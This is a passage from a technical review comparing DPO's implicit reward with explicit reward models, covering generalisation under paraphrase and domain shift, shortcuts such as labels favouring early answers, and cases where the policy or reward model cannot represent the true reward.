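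Swamy and colleagues also found a gap on familiar data. On preferences between summaries, held-out accuracy fell when they replaced the explicit reward with a sum of token log-probabilities, and fell again when they added the reference policy, as DPO does. Public models show the same order in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models generalise across varied preferences. The DPO-trained 8B version of Tülu 3 averaged 55.4 by implicit reward, while Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit model of the same size, averaged 68.0. The two models were trained on different data, so this comparison can't show whether the type of reward model caused the difference.

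### What one training step changes

To find the cause, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one gradient step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They held the hidden representations fixed, so that training changes only $u$ in the explicit model and only the unembedding matrix in the implicit one. For the explicit reward, the change is

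$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{ex}}(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\; h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big[h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the same kind of weight as in DPO's gradient. The new response gains reward if its hidden representation is more closely aligned with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. Its exact words matter only through that representation. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar representations, so a step that rewards "yes" should also reward "certainly".

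The implicit reward is easiest to follow when responses are one token long. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" with probability 0.4, "no" with 0.3, "certainly" with 0.2 and "nope" with 0.1, and a label ranks "yes" above "no". The gradient changes only the rows of the unembedding matrix for "yes" and "no". If the step raises the score of "yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "no" by 0.1, the softmax rescales all four probabilities. "Certainly" and "nope" each lose about 1.3% of their probability, so the step doesn't teach the model which of these two is better.

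In longer responses, every token of the new response interacts with every token of the chosen and rejected ones:

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{im}}(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2\,\big[S(y_c) - S(y_r)\big], \qquad S(v) = \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(v)\; h(\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\cdot h(x,v_{<l})$$

The dot products now compare the contexts that precede two tokens. The coefficient in front of them depends on the tokens themselves:

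$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - \pi_\theta(\bar y_k \mid x, v_{<l}) - \pi_\theta(v_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_t \pi_\theta(t \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k})\,\pi_\theta(t \mid x, v_{<l})$$

The first term is one if the two tokens are identical and zero otherwise. The coefficient is positive for identical tokens, so a response's reward rises when it shares a token with the chosen response in a similar context. The coefficient can be negative for different tokens, especially when each would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as is often the case with synonyms.

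With the probabilities above in both contexts, the coefficient between a "yes" in the chosen response and a "yes" in the new one is 0.5, while for "certainly" it is −0.3 and for "nope" −0.2. The chosen "yes" pushes "certainly" down more than "nope" because "certainly" was the more likely alternative. In the one-token case, the rejected "no" exactly offsets this difference. In longer responses, "yes" and "no" usually follow different words, and the two effects may not cancel.

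### A theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues proved a theorem about the one-token case. It assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed, every training response is a single token, and both kinds of model can fit the training set perfectly. Under these assumptions, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate brings both to perfect accuracy on the training pairs. The test uses pairs of single tokens that never appeared as training responses.

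On these pairs, the implicit reward has a ranking accuracy of exactly 0.5 at every step of training, because two unseen tokens start with equal rewards that always change by the same amount, and the paper counts a tie as half correct. The explicit reward can do better. In the training set, one direction separates chosen from rejected representations by the widest margin. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that this direction ranks correctly.

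So the explicit model's advantage depends on the language model it started from. If the representations of "certainly" and "nope" do not differ in the same way as those of "yes" and "no", the theorem does not guarantee this advantage. The result is also compatible with the equivalence of the two methods, which guarantees a single answer only with sufficient coverage. Labels on "yes" and "no" do not determine how to rank "certainly" and "nope", and the two kinds of model generalise to these words differently.

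The assumptions make the contrast as sharp as possible. With a one-token response, the implicit reward uses a hidden representation of the prompt but not of the response, so the response's meaning cannot influence the score. In a long response, earlier tokens form part of the context for later ones, and ordinary training also changes the representations. Experiments are needed to determine whether the effect persists under these conditions.

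### The paraphrase test

In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no", and always labelled agreement as better. They trained the reward models on 80 prompts, updating all parameters, then tested them on the original responses and on new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope". The figures are accuracies at ranking responses by reward, averaged over four small language models and three runs of each.

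| Responses | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Training and new | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | New | 1.00 | 0.019 |

Other learning rates and values of beta gave similar results.

An accuracy near zero is stranger than one near a half, because it means the implicit reward almost always ranked disagreement higher than agreement. Razin and colleagues point to the negative coefficients in their formula, but the wording of their paraphrases may also have contributed. In training, every chosen response opens with "A" or "In", and every rejected one with "Considering" or "My". Both paraphrased agreeing responses open with "My", which training had penalised, while both disagreeing ones open with "I", which no training response opens with. Other paraphrases might have given an accuracy closer to a half.

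If so, the experiment still supports the main claim. It is also directly relevant to shortcuts, because the opening word predicted every training label just as well as agreement did. The explicit models had the same opportunity to rely on the opening word, but they ranked the paraphrases by agreement.

### Chat and mathematics

Razin and colleagues then trained six instruction-tuned models, with one to eight billion parameters, on ordinary preference data. They used either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contains solutions to mathematics problems. Both kinds of reward model ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly. The tests included UltraFeedback responses paraphrased or translated by GPT-4.1, and the mathematics and code parts of RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

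| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
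| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The paper distinguishes token-level shifts, where similar content appears in different words, from domain shifts, where the subject changes. For models trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward averaged 66.5% accuracy under token-level shift, compared with 60.2% for the implicit reward. Under domain shift, the implicit reward did better, averaging 72.0% compared with 62.1% for the explicit reward. After training on RewardMATH, both were close to chance under domain shift (50.5% for the explicit reward and 51.7% for the implicit reward) because neither learned much about chat from mathematics.

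The chat results support the theory less clearly than these averages suggest. The implicit reward was less accurate throughout, but rewriting the responses lowered its accuracy by only 4.4 points, compared with 8.7 for the explicit reward. Razin and colleagues argue that the held-out test is close to a token-level shift, since its responses resemble the training responses in content but use different words. That is plausible, particularly with only 2,000 training pairs. The small training set may also explain why they found a gap on held-out pairs where Lin and colleagues found almost none.

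RewardMATH provides stronger evidence. Both kinds of model did equally well on held-out pairs, but on another set of mathematics problems the implicit reward fell to chance while the explicit reward reached 98.8%. The explicit models did better on the new dataset than on their own, which is a little suspicious. The new pairs are probably easier to tell apart, possibly by some feature of style that the two datasets share rather than by correctness. Ranking accuracy cannot show whether the models relied on style or correctness.

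Sensitivity to wording also does not explain why the implicit reward did better on code after both kinds of training, and on RewardBench mathematics after training on chat. Razin and colleagues leave this unexplained, but expect other factors to affect how the two kinds of reward generalise.

Experiments ruled out two simpler explanations for the gap. The first was that the implicit reward depends on the hidden representations of earlier tokens, which may be misleading, while the explicit reward uses only the final one. But an explicit model that averaged the representations of all the response's tokens behaved much like the standard explicit model. The second was that the implicit reward includes a reference policy, but removing it did not close the gap either.

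A third kind of reward model shows the language model a finished response, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. It scored 91.8% on RewardBench mathematics after training on RewardMATH, and 66.6% under token-level shift after training on UltraFeedback, almost the same as the explicit reward. This reward is also a token probability, so using token probabilities can't be the problem in itself. The more likely cause is scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens.

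### Judging and generating

A competing explanation for the gap in ranking accuracy is that an implicit reward model may have a harder task to learn. It is also a policy that generates responses, and producing an answer is often harder than checking one.

Swamy and colleagues develop this idea. A policy's next-token scores have to reflect everything that might follow each token, which makes them closer to a Q-function, the reinforcement learning term for the value of taking an action in a given state. For the train question, the score for opening with "13:15" must already reflect whether that time is right. An explicit reward model scores the response after the working has been written. The two kinds of model may be able to express the same rewards, but Swamy and colleagues propose that training needs fewer examples to find simple functions, and that a good reward model is often a simpler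 function than a good policy. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model's scores to train the policy.

The evidence comes from summarisation. Explicit reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Ranking new samples from a DPO-trained policy with an explicit reward model, then running DPO again on those rankings, improved the policy without any new human labels.

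If the hypothesis is right, this improvement should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging. The second round of DPO then raised the win rate by only about one percentage point. Next, they labelled full-length summaries by ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. Judging by this measure requires having learned the reference for each prompt, and a model that has learned it can write it out. The second round brought no improvement in this test.

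The 2025 workshop paper *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* also identifies the difficulty of generation as a cause. It reports that the DPO objective needs a larger model to fit well, and that a large vocabulary with many rare tokens slows learning. As a remedy, it removes the softmax from the implicit reward. With fixed representations, this would leave only the first term of the coefficient in Razin and colleagues' formula. A chosen "yes" would no longer lower the reward for "certainly", but would not raise it either.

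Razin and colleagues reply that an implicit reward model can learn to rank responses correctly without learning to generate correct ones. The implicit reward depends only on a ratio of two probabilities, and both can be tiny. Suppose correct responses to a prompt have a total probability of one in a billion, and training doubles the probability of each while scaling down all the others slightly so that the total remains one. Every correct response now has a higher implicit reward than every incorrect one, by at least $\beta \ln 2$, but the model would still produce a correct response only about twice in a billion attempts. More generally, Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward can separate all correct from all incorrect responses by a margin $\delta$ even if the probability of a correct response grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

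They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check, but no one knows an efficient general method for finding one. Each prompt described a graph with ten vertices. The chosen response was a valid cycle, and the rejected one listed the same vertices in an order that does not form a cycle. After training on 1,000 pairs, Pythia-1B, a small open model, ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly as an implicit reward model and 98.0% as an explicit one. They then sampled one response from the implicit model for each training and test graph, and none was a correct cycle.

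This shows that an implicit reward model can learn to rank without first learning to generate. It does not settle whether such a model needs more data, as Swamy and colleagues propose, because both kinds of model were close to perfect, which left little room for a difference to show. The task also suits a reward summed over tokens, because an invalid route usually contains a particular step where no edge leads to the next vertex. An essay whose last paragraph undermines its first might be harder to score in this way. Razin and colleagues accept that a gap between generation and verification may explain why policies trained by RLHF outperform those trained by DPO, but they object to using it to explain ranking accuracy.

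The summarisation tests don't settle which account is right either. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so a reward that relies on exact words should lose little there, and both accounts predict the result. Swamy and colleagues found almost no benefit from an explicit reward model on two-word summaries, even though the theorem about unseen tokens concerns the shortest possible responses. This fits the generation account better, but they measured the quality of the final policy rather than ranking accuracy, and two-word summaries may often reuse words from training. Both mechanisms could well be at work.

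### Shortcuts in wording and in structure

Razin and colleagues did not add a shortcut to the labels in their experiments, so applying their results to shortcuts requires inference, and the conclusion depends on how the shortcut appears in the text.

Some shortcuts consist of fixed wording, such as a stock opening, a polite closing or the blue diamond emojis in the experiment by Moya, Matlia and colleagues. The implicit reward can learn these easily because the same tokens recur in similar contexts and each pair strengthens the same terms. An explicit model can learn them too, but the two should differ when the wording changes. If raters favour responses that open with "Great question!", the implicit reward may give little or no credit to "What a good thing to ask!", while an explicit model may treat the two openings alike. An explicit model's ability to recognise a good answer in new words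 would also help it recognise a reworded shortcut.

An early answer is a structural feature, identified by its position at the start of the response. Answers such as "13:15 local time", "Yes" and "About forty kilometres" have no words in common. If the final hidden representation encodes that the answer came before the reasoning, an explicit model can reward this with a single direction in $u$, for any topic and perhaps in any language. It may then learn the shortcut from fewer pairs and apply it more widely than an implicit model would. However, the representation at the end of a long response may not retain how the response began.

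The implicit reward can learn the same preference for early answers in another way, through a response's opening words. Responses that reason first often begin with one of a few words, such as "To", "First" or "Let's", and training can make these openings less likely. Early answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions also have predictable openings, nearly always "Yes", "No" or a letter. The implicit reward may therefore learn to favour early answers more easily where openings are uniform than where they vary.

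The same reasoning applies to using ties to correct the shortcut. If all the ties use one template, such as "The answer is" at the start or at the end, an implicit reward might stop favouring early answers in that template but still favour them in other wordings. An explicit reward might generalise the correction to more of those wordings.

One could test this inference directly by training both kinds of reward model on labels that favour early answers, then having them rank pairs of equally good responses in which the early answer uses unfamiliar wording or another language. If the inference is right, the explicit model's preference for the early answer would mostly persist, while the implicit model's would weaken.

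## Labels that favour early answers

An early answer takes up only a few tokens, but the model writes the rest of the response with that answer already in its context. An explicit reward model scores those tokens only as part of the finished response. DPO's implicit reward has a separate term for each token, and the terms for the answer don't depend on later tokens.

### One score at the end or a sum over tokens

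Suppose the labels contain a bonus $b$ for opening with the answer, and nothing else. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the reference policy opens with its answer, and $p_1$ the same probability under the optimal policy for this reward. All responses that open with an answer have the same reward, so their probabilities relative to each other don't change, and neither do those of the responses that reason first. Only the split between the two groups changes. The difference in implicit reward between an early and a late response therefore comes entirely from the opening:

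$$\beta\left[\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} - \ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right] = b$$

After the opening, the optimal policy continues exactly as the reference policy would. With beta at 1 and the bonus of 2.20 from the earlier example, the probability of an opening that answers early rises from 50% to 90%. This assumes that the first words settle whether the response answers early. If it begins "The train", that is settled a few words later, and the bonus changes the probabilities of those words instead.

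Real training does not have to divide the credit this way, because the DPO loss depends only on the total margin. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the same beta multiplies every token's contribution. Suppose two responses have 200 tokens each and the margin between them is 2.2 at a beta of 1. If the whole margin comes from the opening, the odds of the chosen opening against the rejected one rise ninefold. If every position contributes 0.011, those odds rise by about 1%. The loss and the ranking by implicit reward are the same in both cases, but the way the policy begins its responses changes noticeably only in the first.

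Gradients tend to be larger at the start of a response, which is usually its least predictable part. When a model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that token's own score is only 0.01, whereas at a probability of 0.2 it is 0.8. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that DPO mainly changes the early tokens and leaves later predictions close to those of the starting model.

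Training an explicit reward model uses only its output at the last token, so there is no sum to divide. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained both kinds of reward model on the same preference dataset, Skywork, and measured how accurately their rewards ranked responses at the end of each response and halfway through. A third kind was an explicit model with two extra loss terms that pull the output at every token towards the final score.

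| Starting model | Explicit, end | Explicit, halfway | Implicit, end | Implicit, halfway | Explicit with extra terms, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 78.2% | 73.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 83.0% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 84.4% | 79.8% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 82.6% | 78.3% | 88.9% |

The implicit reward reaches most of its final accuracy by the halfway point, while the standard explicit model is close to chance there. This doesn't mean that an explicit model ignores how a response begins. Its last token can draw on the whole text, and the final column shows that the first half contains plenty of information about the label. The standard model's intermediate outputs are noise because nothing in training gives them a meaning. (The implicit models' lower accuracy at the end may partly reflect tuning, since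 Nikulkov used a different learning rate and different software for them.)

Explicit reward scores can depend on the order of answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested explicit reward models on one-sentence responses that list several possible answers, one of them correct. Every model's accuracy depended on where the correct answer appeared in the list, and all but one model favoured the first position over the last. However, listing an answer first differs from committing to it, and these lists are much shorter than ordinary responses.

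### How early the preference shows

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, asked how much of a response a model needs in order to learn from a preference label. They cut both responses in every pair to the same fraction of their original length, then trained explicit reward models on the shortened pairs, starting from Gemma-2B-it, a small open model. The table shows how accurately the models ranked RewardBench responses by reward.

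| Training pairs | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| SHP | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

Discarding half of every response barely hurt performance, and on the RLHFlow data it helped. Language models wrote the responses in three of the four datasets, and since they write from left to right, the early signal might be a by-product of how they generate text. But the pattern was the same in SHP (last row), where people wrote the responses and supplied the preferences.

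The totals were steady, but accuracy within individual categories changed a lot. With half of each Skywork response, accuracy on chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 77.7%. For RLHFlow, accuracy on reasoning rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. It would be odd if the second half of a response were of so little use in judging reasoning. Perhaps truncation removed something misleading, or perhaps results for a model of this size vary a lot between runs.

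DPO gave a similar result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 before training. This rose to 24.9% after DPO on full Skywork responses and to 25.2% after DPO on the first half of each response. DPO on only the first quarter gave no gain.

Qi and colleagues then compared the next-token probabilities of an existing DPO-trained Llama 3 model with those of its reference policy on 1,000 instructions. The KL divergence was high for the first tokens and fell considerably as the response went on. They also tested responses in which the DPO policy generated the first tokens and the reference policy generated the rest. For a given total divergence, this gave a higher reward than blending the two policies at every token.

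A bonus for early answers would produce this pattern, but so would many harmless preferences. A policy that had learned to open with a sound plan would also differ from its reference mainly at the start, because the reference could carry out the plan once it was written. Or suppose someone asks why the sky is blue, and one response opens with the scattering of sunlight while the other opens with reflections from the sea. A rater could stop reading after one sentence and still choose correctly. The experiments therefore show that much of the preference can be determined from the start of a response, but they don't establish that relying on the start is a shortcut.

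Distinguishing the two would require pairs in which the opening favours one response and the rest favours the other, such as a confident opening with faulty working against a hesitant opening with sound working. Truncation removes the text that would reveal this conflict. Because it keeps the same fraction of each response, the longer response also stays longer, and a model can still use length as a shortcut to predict the label. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated responses may improve benchmark scores while moving models away from what people value.

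### Whether DPO separates openings enough

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite concern, that DPO trains openings too weakly. Mistakes in the first tokens affect everything after them, but the implicit reward counts all tokens equally, and later tokens vastly outnumber the first few. DPO can therefore produce a wide reward margin between two complete responses while their prefixes, the partial responses up to some token, have nearly equal rewards. The evenly spread margin above is an extreme case of this. Xiao, Chen and colleagues call the resulting mismatch between training and generation the reward-generation gap.

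One study measured a prefix's quality by having a model complete it several times and averaging the scores an explicit reward model gave the completions. In 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs, even very short prefixes of chosen responses led to better completions than prefixes of rejected ones. The advantage grew with prefix length, but more and more slowly.

Their remedy, called POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and then runs DPO as usual. The cut-off point varies between pairs, which trains the policy to distinguish preferred from rejected prefixes at many lengths. POET raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for all four starting models, but the raw win rate fell for two of them.

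Equal lengths also prevent DPO from using length to predict the label, so better openings may not explain the whole improvement. All four POET-trained models wrote shorter responses than their ordinary DPO counterparts. But when the original fine-tuned model completed prefixes from both versions, those from the POET-trained models led to higher-scoring responses at every length tested.

The two papers are compatible. The labels can be largely predictable from the first half of a response, as Qi and colleagues found, even though the DPO loss doesn't ensure that the policy separates the first halves of preferred and rejected responses. A policy can also change most at the start of its responses and still change too little there. In Nikulkov's experiments, the implicit reward ranked half-responses nearly as well as whole ones, so poor separation does not seem to be a serious problem by the halfway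 point. It could still be a problem in the first dozen tokens, where an early answer appears.

If the labels favour early answers, stronger training on openings would be unhelpful because it would strengthen that preference too. POET could even add to the preference by cutting both responses to equal length. If the response that reasons first is longer than the one that answers first, the cut may remove its answer.

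### Answers without working

DPO can fail on answers without reasoning even when the labels reward only correctness. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query written in SQL. They trained ten open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on Bird, a benchmark whose training examples contain a question and a finished query but no reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, each model wrote several queries per question. The researchers ran the queries and paired one that returned the right records with one that did not.

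They then repeated the procedure with step-by-step reasoning before each query. For the fine-tuning stage, GPT-4o-mini wrote this reasoning after being given the correct query. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's query returned the right records. The last two rows are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the ten models.

| | Query only | Reasoning, then query |
|---|---|---|
| Models that DPO improved | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
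| Change in accuracy from DPO, in points | −1.3 to +0.8 | +0.8 to +4.5 |
| Accuracy before and after DPO | 58.8%, 59.0% | 57.4%, 61.9% |
| Queries that would not run, before and after DPO | 2.0%, 19.6% | 7.6%, 5.1% |

The accuracy figures come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. When the models sampled at random instead, DPO on bare queries helped all ten slightly, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. "Failed" therefore slightly overstates the result, though the contrast with DPO on data that includes reasoning is clear. Synthetic reasoning from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters also made DPO effective, so the quality of the reasoning was not decisive.

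The implicit reward was misleading in the bare-query runs. Accuracy peaked and then fell during training, while the average implicit reward of the model's own queries kept rising. In one query that would not run, a wrong token that appears nowhere in the training data got a very high implicit reward. In the runs with reasoning, the implicit reward levelled off when accuracy did, and it ranked correct responses above incorrect ones more reliably.

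A bare query is an extreme form of early answer, because the answer starts at the first token. The labels in this study did not reward leaving out reasoning, since the chosen and rejected responses in a pair either both contained it or both lacked it. The results therefore concern DPO on responses that have no reasoning to improve. Reasoning may help because it spells out intermediate decisions that a query only implies. One common error was to link two database tables directly when they needed a third table in between. DPO fixed 32% of such table-joining errors with reasoning and 16% without it.

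Two studies tested what finished models do after committing to an answer; neither involved preference training. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an open model had to choose between walking and driving in a situation where driving was right. It chose walking in 194 of 210 attempts. When a required format put an "Action" slot early in the response, the model chose wrongly in all 40 sampled responses, compared with 34 of 40 when it was given only the question. This is weak evidence about the format because it comes from one question, which the model usually got wrong even without the format.

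*Value Leakage* (2026) examined estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 made while reasoning. Each question had a threshold, with a "good" side that suited the model's values. The final answer was on the good side in 92% of cases where the first estimate was, and in 48% of cases where the first estimate was on the other side. The authors think the model probably anchors on its first estimate, although the first and last estimates may also agree because they rest on the same knowledge. Later reasoning did overturn many of the early estimates, which can't happen if a model states its answer and stops.

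### Correctness labels and gains on reasoning

A preference for early answers would matter less if DPO learned strongly from which answer was right. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the correctness of the final answer contributes. They used Nemotron-4B to write solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems, then trained Nemotron-8B with DPO on pairs of these solutions. In one run, the chosen solution was correct and the rejected one incorrect. In the others, both were correct, both were incorrect, or the chosen solution was incorrect and the rejected one correct.

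All four runs, including the one with reversed labels, improved on the starting model's average of about 71.1% on mathematics benchmarks. The conventional pairs did best, at 73.0%, and pairs of incorrect solutions did worst, at 71.9%. The spread was smaller on science and engineering questions, from 56.6% to 57.3%, and runs with an incorrect rejected solution did slightly better than the others.

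Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. In other experiments, the most consistently effective way to choose training pairs was by how well each step followed from the last. But reasoning quality does not easily explain the gains from the reversed pairs. Solutions that reach the wrong answer probably contain worse reasoning on average, so those labels should have taught the model to reason worse. The gains may come partly from something that all four sets share, such as the format of the smaller model's solutions. The gains are also small, and the starting model was already strong at mathematics.

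*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite, since it found that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses. But quality in that paper covers much more than a correct final answer, and Lee and colleagues drew all their solutions for this test from a single model, which limits how much quality could vary.

DPO can learn undesirable habits in place of correctness. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined datasets in which one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Any habit that distinguishes the two models then predicts the label. During training, the implicit reward's ranking accuracy differed by about 27% between these datasets and datasets built with a pool of models and a judge, and the high accuracy did not bring a matching improvement in the policy. If the model that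 writes the chosen responses usually answers first and the other usually reasons first, early answers become a shortcut without any rater preferring them.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained both an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on labels deliberately made to favour early answers. Qi and colleagues used both methods, but they trained on existing labels and used different starting models and benchmarks for each method. Nikulkov used the same preference pairs and starting models for both kinds of reward and measured accuracy by position, but did not vary where the answer appears.

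The closest DPO experiments were meant to improve reasoning. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that, after supervised fine-tuning, its 8-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning in 64.5% of responses. DPO on preference pairs that differed mainly in the reasoning, not the final answer, got the model to write reasoning again and recovered part of its lost benchmark performance. This is the opposite of training a model to answer early, and it suggests that preference pairs can change whether a model works through a problem first.

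*Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) comes closer because its labels reward speed. Its speech model begins to reason before the speaker has finished the question, and the DPO pairs favour reasoning that is both correct and short. The labels therefore favour a fast answer only if it is right, whereas a shortcut is rewarded even when the answer is wrong.

The test proposed at the end of the previous section could also show which tokens in a response account for its implicit reward, if the training pairs varied correctness and answer position independently. If DPO comes close to its optimum, most of the difference in implicit reward between an early and a late answer of equal quality should come from the first few tokens. Researchers could then edit the working after an early answer so that it contradicts the answer. An explicit reward model might lower its score for the whole response,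 while the implicit reward could fall only through the tokens after the answer, because the edit would not change the reward for earlier tokens.

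## When the policy cannot represent the reward, or data are scarce

A model can also learn the wrong preference about early answers because it cannot represent the right one. Developers often train only some of a model's layers, or pair a large policy with a much smaller reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, combined a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. The model may then be unable to represent the true reward or the best policy, which is known as misspecification. When this happens, DPO and two-stage RLHF can reach different policies even with unlimited labels and exact optimisation.

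Shi and colleagues worked out which method does better in each case. They score a policy by its value, which is its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

### Two good responses and a bad one

One of their examples has a single prompt with three possible responses. A and B each have a reward of 12, and C has a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, and beta is 1.

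The policy cannot set the three probabilities freely, because C's implicit reward always lies exactly halfway between A's and B's. Training can change only one number, the gap $x$ between A and B, which gives implicit rewards of

$$\hat r(A) = \tfrac{x}{2}, \qquad \hat r(B) = -\tfrac{x}{2}, \qquad \hat r(C) = 0$$

with $x$ limited to values between −4 and 4. No value of $x$ puts both good responses above the bad one.

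DPO finds the policy that best fits the pairwise labels. Pairs of A and C push $x$ up, pairs of B and C push it down by the same amount, and pairs of A and B, which raters split evenly, hold it at zero. DPO therefore returns the reference policy, no matter how much better A and B are than C.

RLHF does better if its reward model can express the true reward. It learns the rewards of 12, 12 and 0, then searches for the available policy with the highest value. Policies at both ends of the range have higher values than those in the middle. At $x = 4$, the policy produces A 87% of the time, C 12% and B 2%, and its value is 9.9, compared with 8 for the reference policy. Producing A instead of B doesn't lower the reward, because the two are equally good. However, the DPO loss penalises this policy heavily for ranking B below C.

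In online DPO, the policy generates new response pairs during training, and raters or a scoring model label them. Shi and colleagues tested this with PILAF, a sampling scheme designed to make the DPO gradient approximate the gradient of the RLHF objective, but training still returned the reference policy. As the policy starts to favour A, pairs of A and C become more common and push $x$ further up, but pairs of A and B push it down more strongly.

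### The four cases

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | No general winner |

When the reward model and the policy model are both expressive enough, RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum, as the first section explained. When only the policy model is too limited, RLHF still has access to the exact reward and finds the best policy in the model's class. DPO is restricted to the same class, so it can match RLHF but not outperform it.

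When only the reward model is too weak to represent the reward, DPO does better instead. Suppose the restriction in the example applies to the explicit reward model, while the policy can take any form. The reward model then gives all three responses the same score, since that is its best fit to the labels. Reinforcement learning relies on these scores, so it has nothing to improve and returns the reference policy, with a value of 8. DPO can fit the labels exactly and reaches the optimum, which splits almost all the probability between A and B and has a value of 11.6.

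If neither the policy nor the reward model can represent the true reward, but both can express the same set of rewards, DPO and RLHF again return the same policy. Online DPO can do better than both. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, and the restriction applies to both models. Ordinary DPO stops at about $x = 1.5$ because pairs of B and C keep $x$ low. Under online DPO, those pairs become rare as the policy moves towards A, and $x$ rises to its limit of 4. The value is 20.3, compared with 15.6 for ordinary DPO and RLHF. However, online DPO gets labels on new responses here, and RLHF could use such labels to update its reward model.

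If neither the policy nor the reward model can represent the true reward, and the two can express different rewards, either RLHF or DPO can do better. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, responses A and B are equally good and C is worse, but the only reward available to RLHF ranks A above B. RLHF still gets a value of 0.73, against 0.67 for DPO, because favouring A reduces the probability of C.

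This example complicates the general principle Shi and colleagues draw, that the method with the better reward produces the better policy, because DPO's reward fits the labels more closely here but its policy is worse. In an appendix, they derive a more suitable measure of reward quality, the squared error in reward differences averaged over pairs that the resulting policy would produce. Reward-model training minimises a different error, on pairs that usually come from another policy.

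### A test on a small language model

Shi and colleagues also tested the cases on GPT-2-large, with an existing model's harmlessness score as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last layer and its scoring layer. They compared RLHF with online DPO, and the results matched the theory:

- With a weak policy and the true reward, RLHF did better.
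- With a full policy and a weak reward model, online DPO did better.
- With both weakened, online DPO did better, which the authors attribute to a particularly weak reward model.

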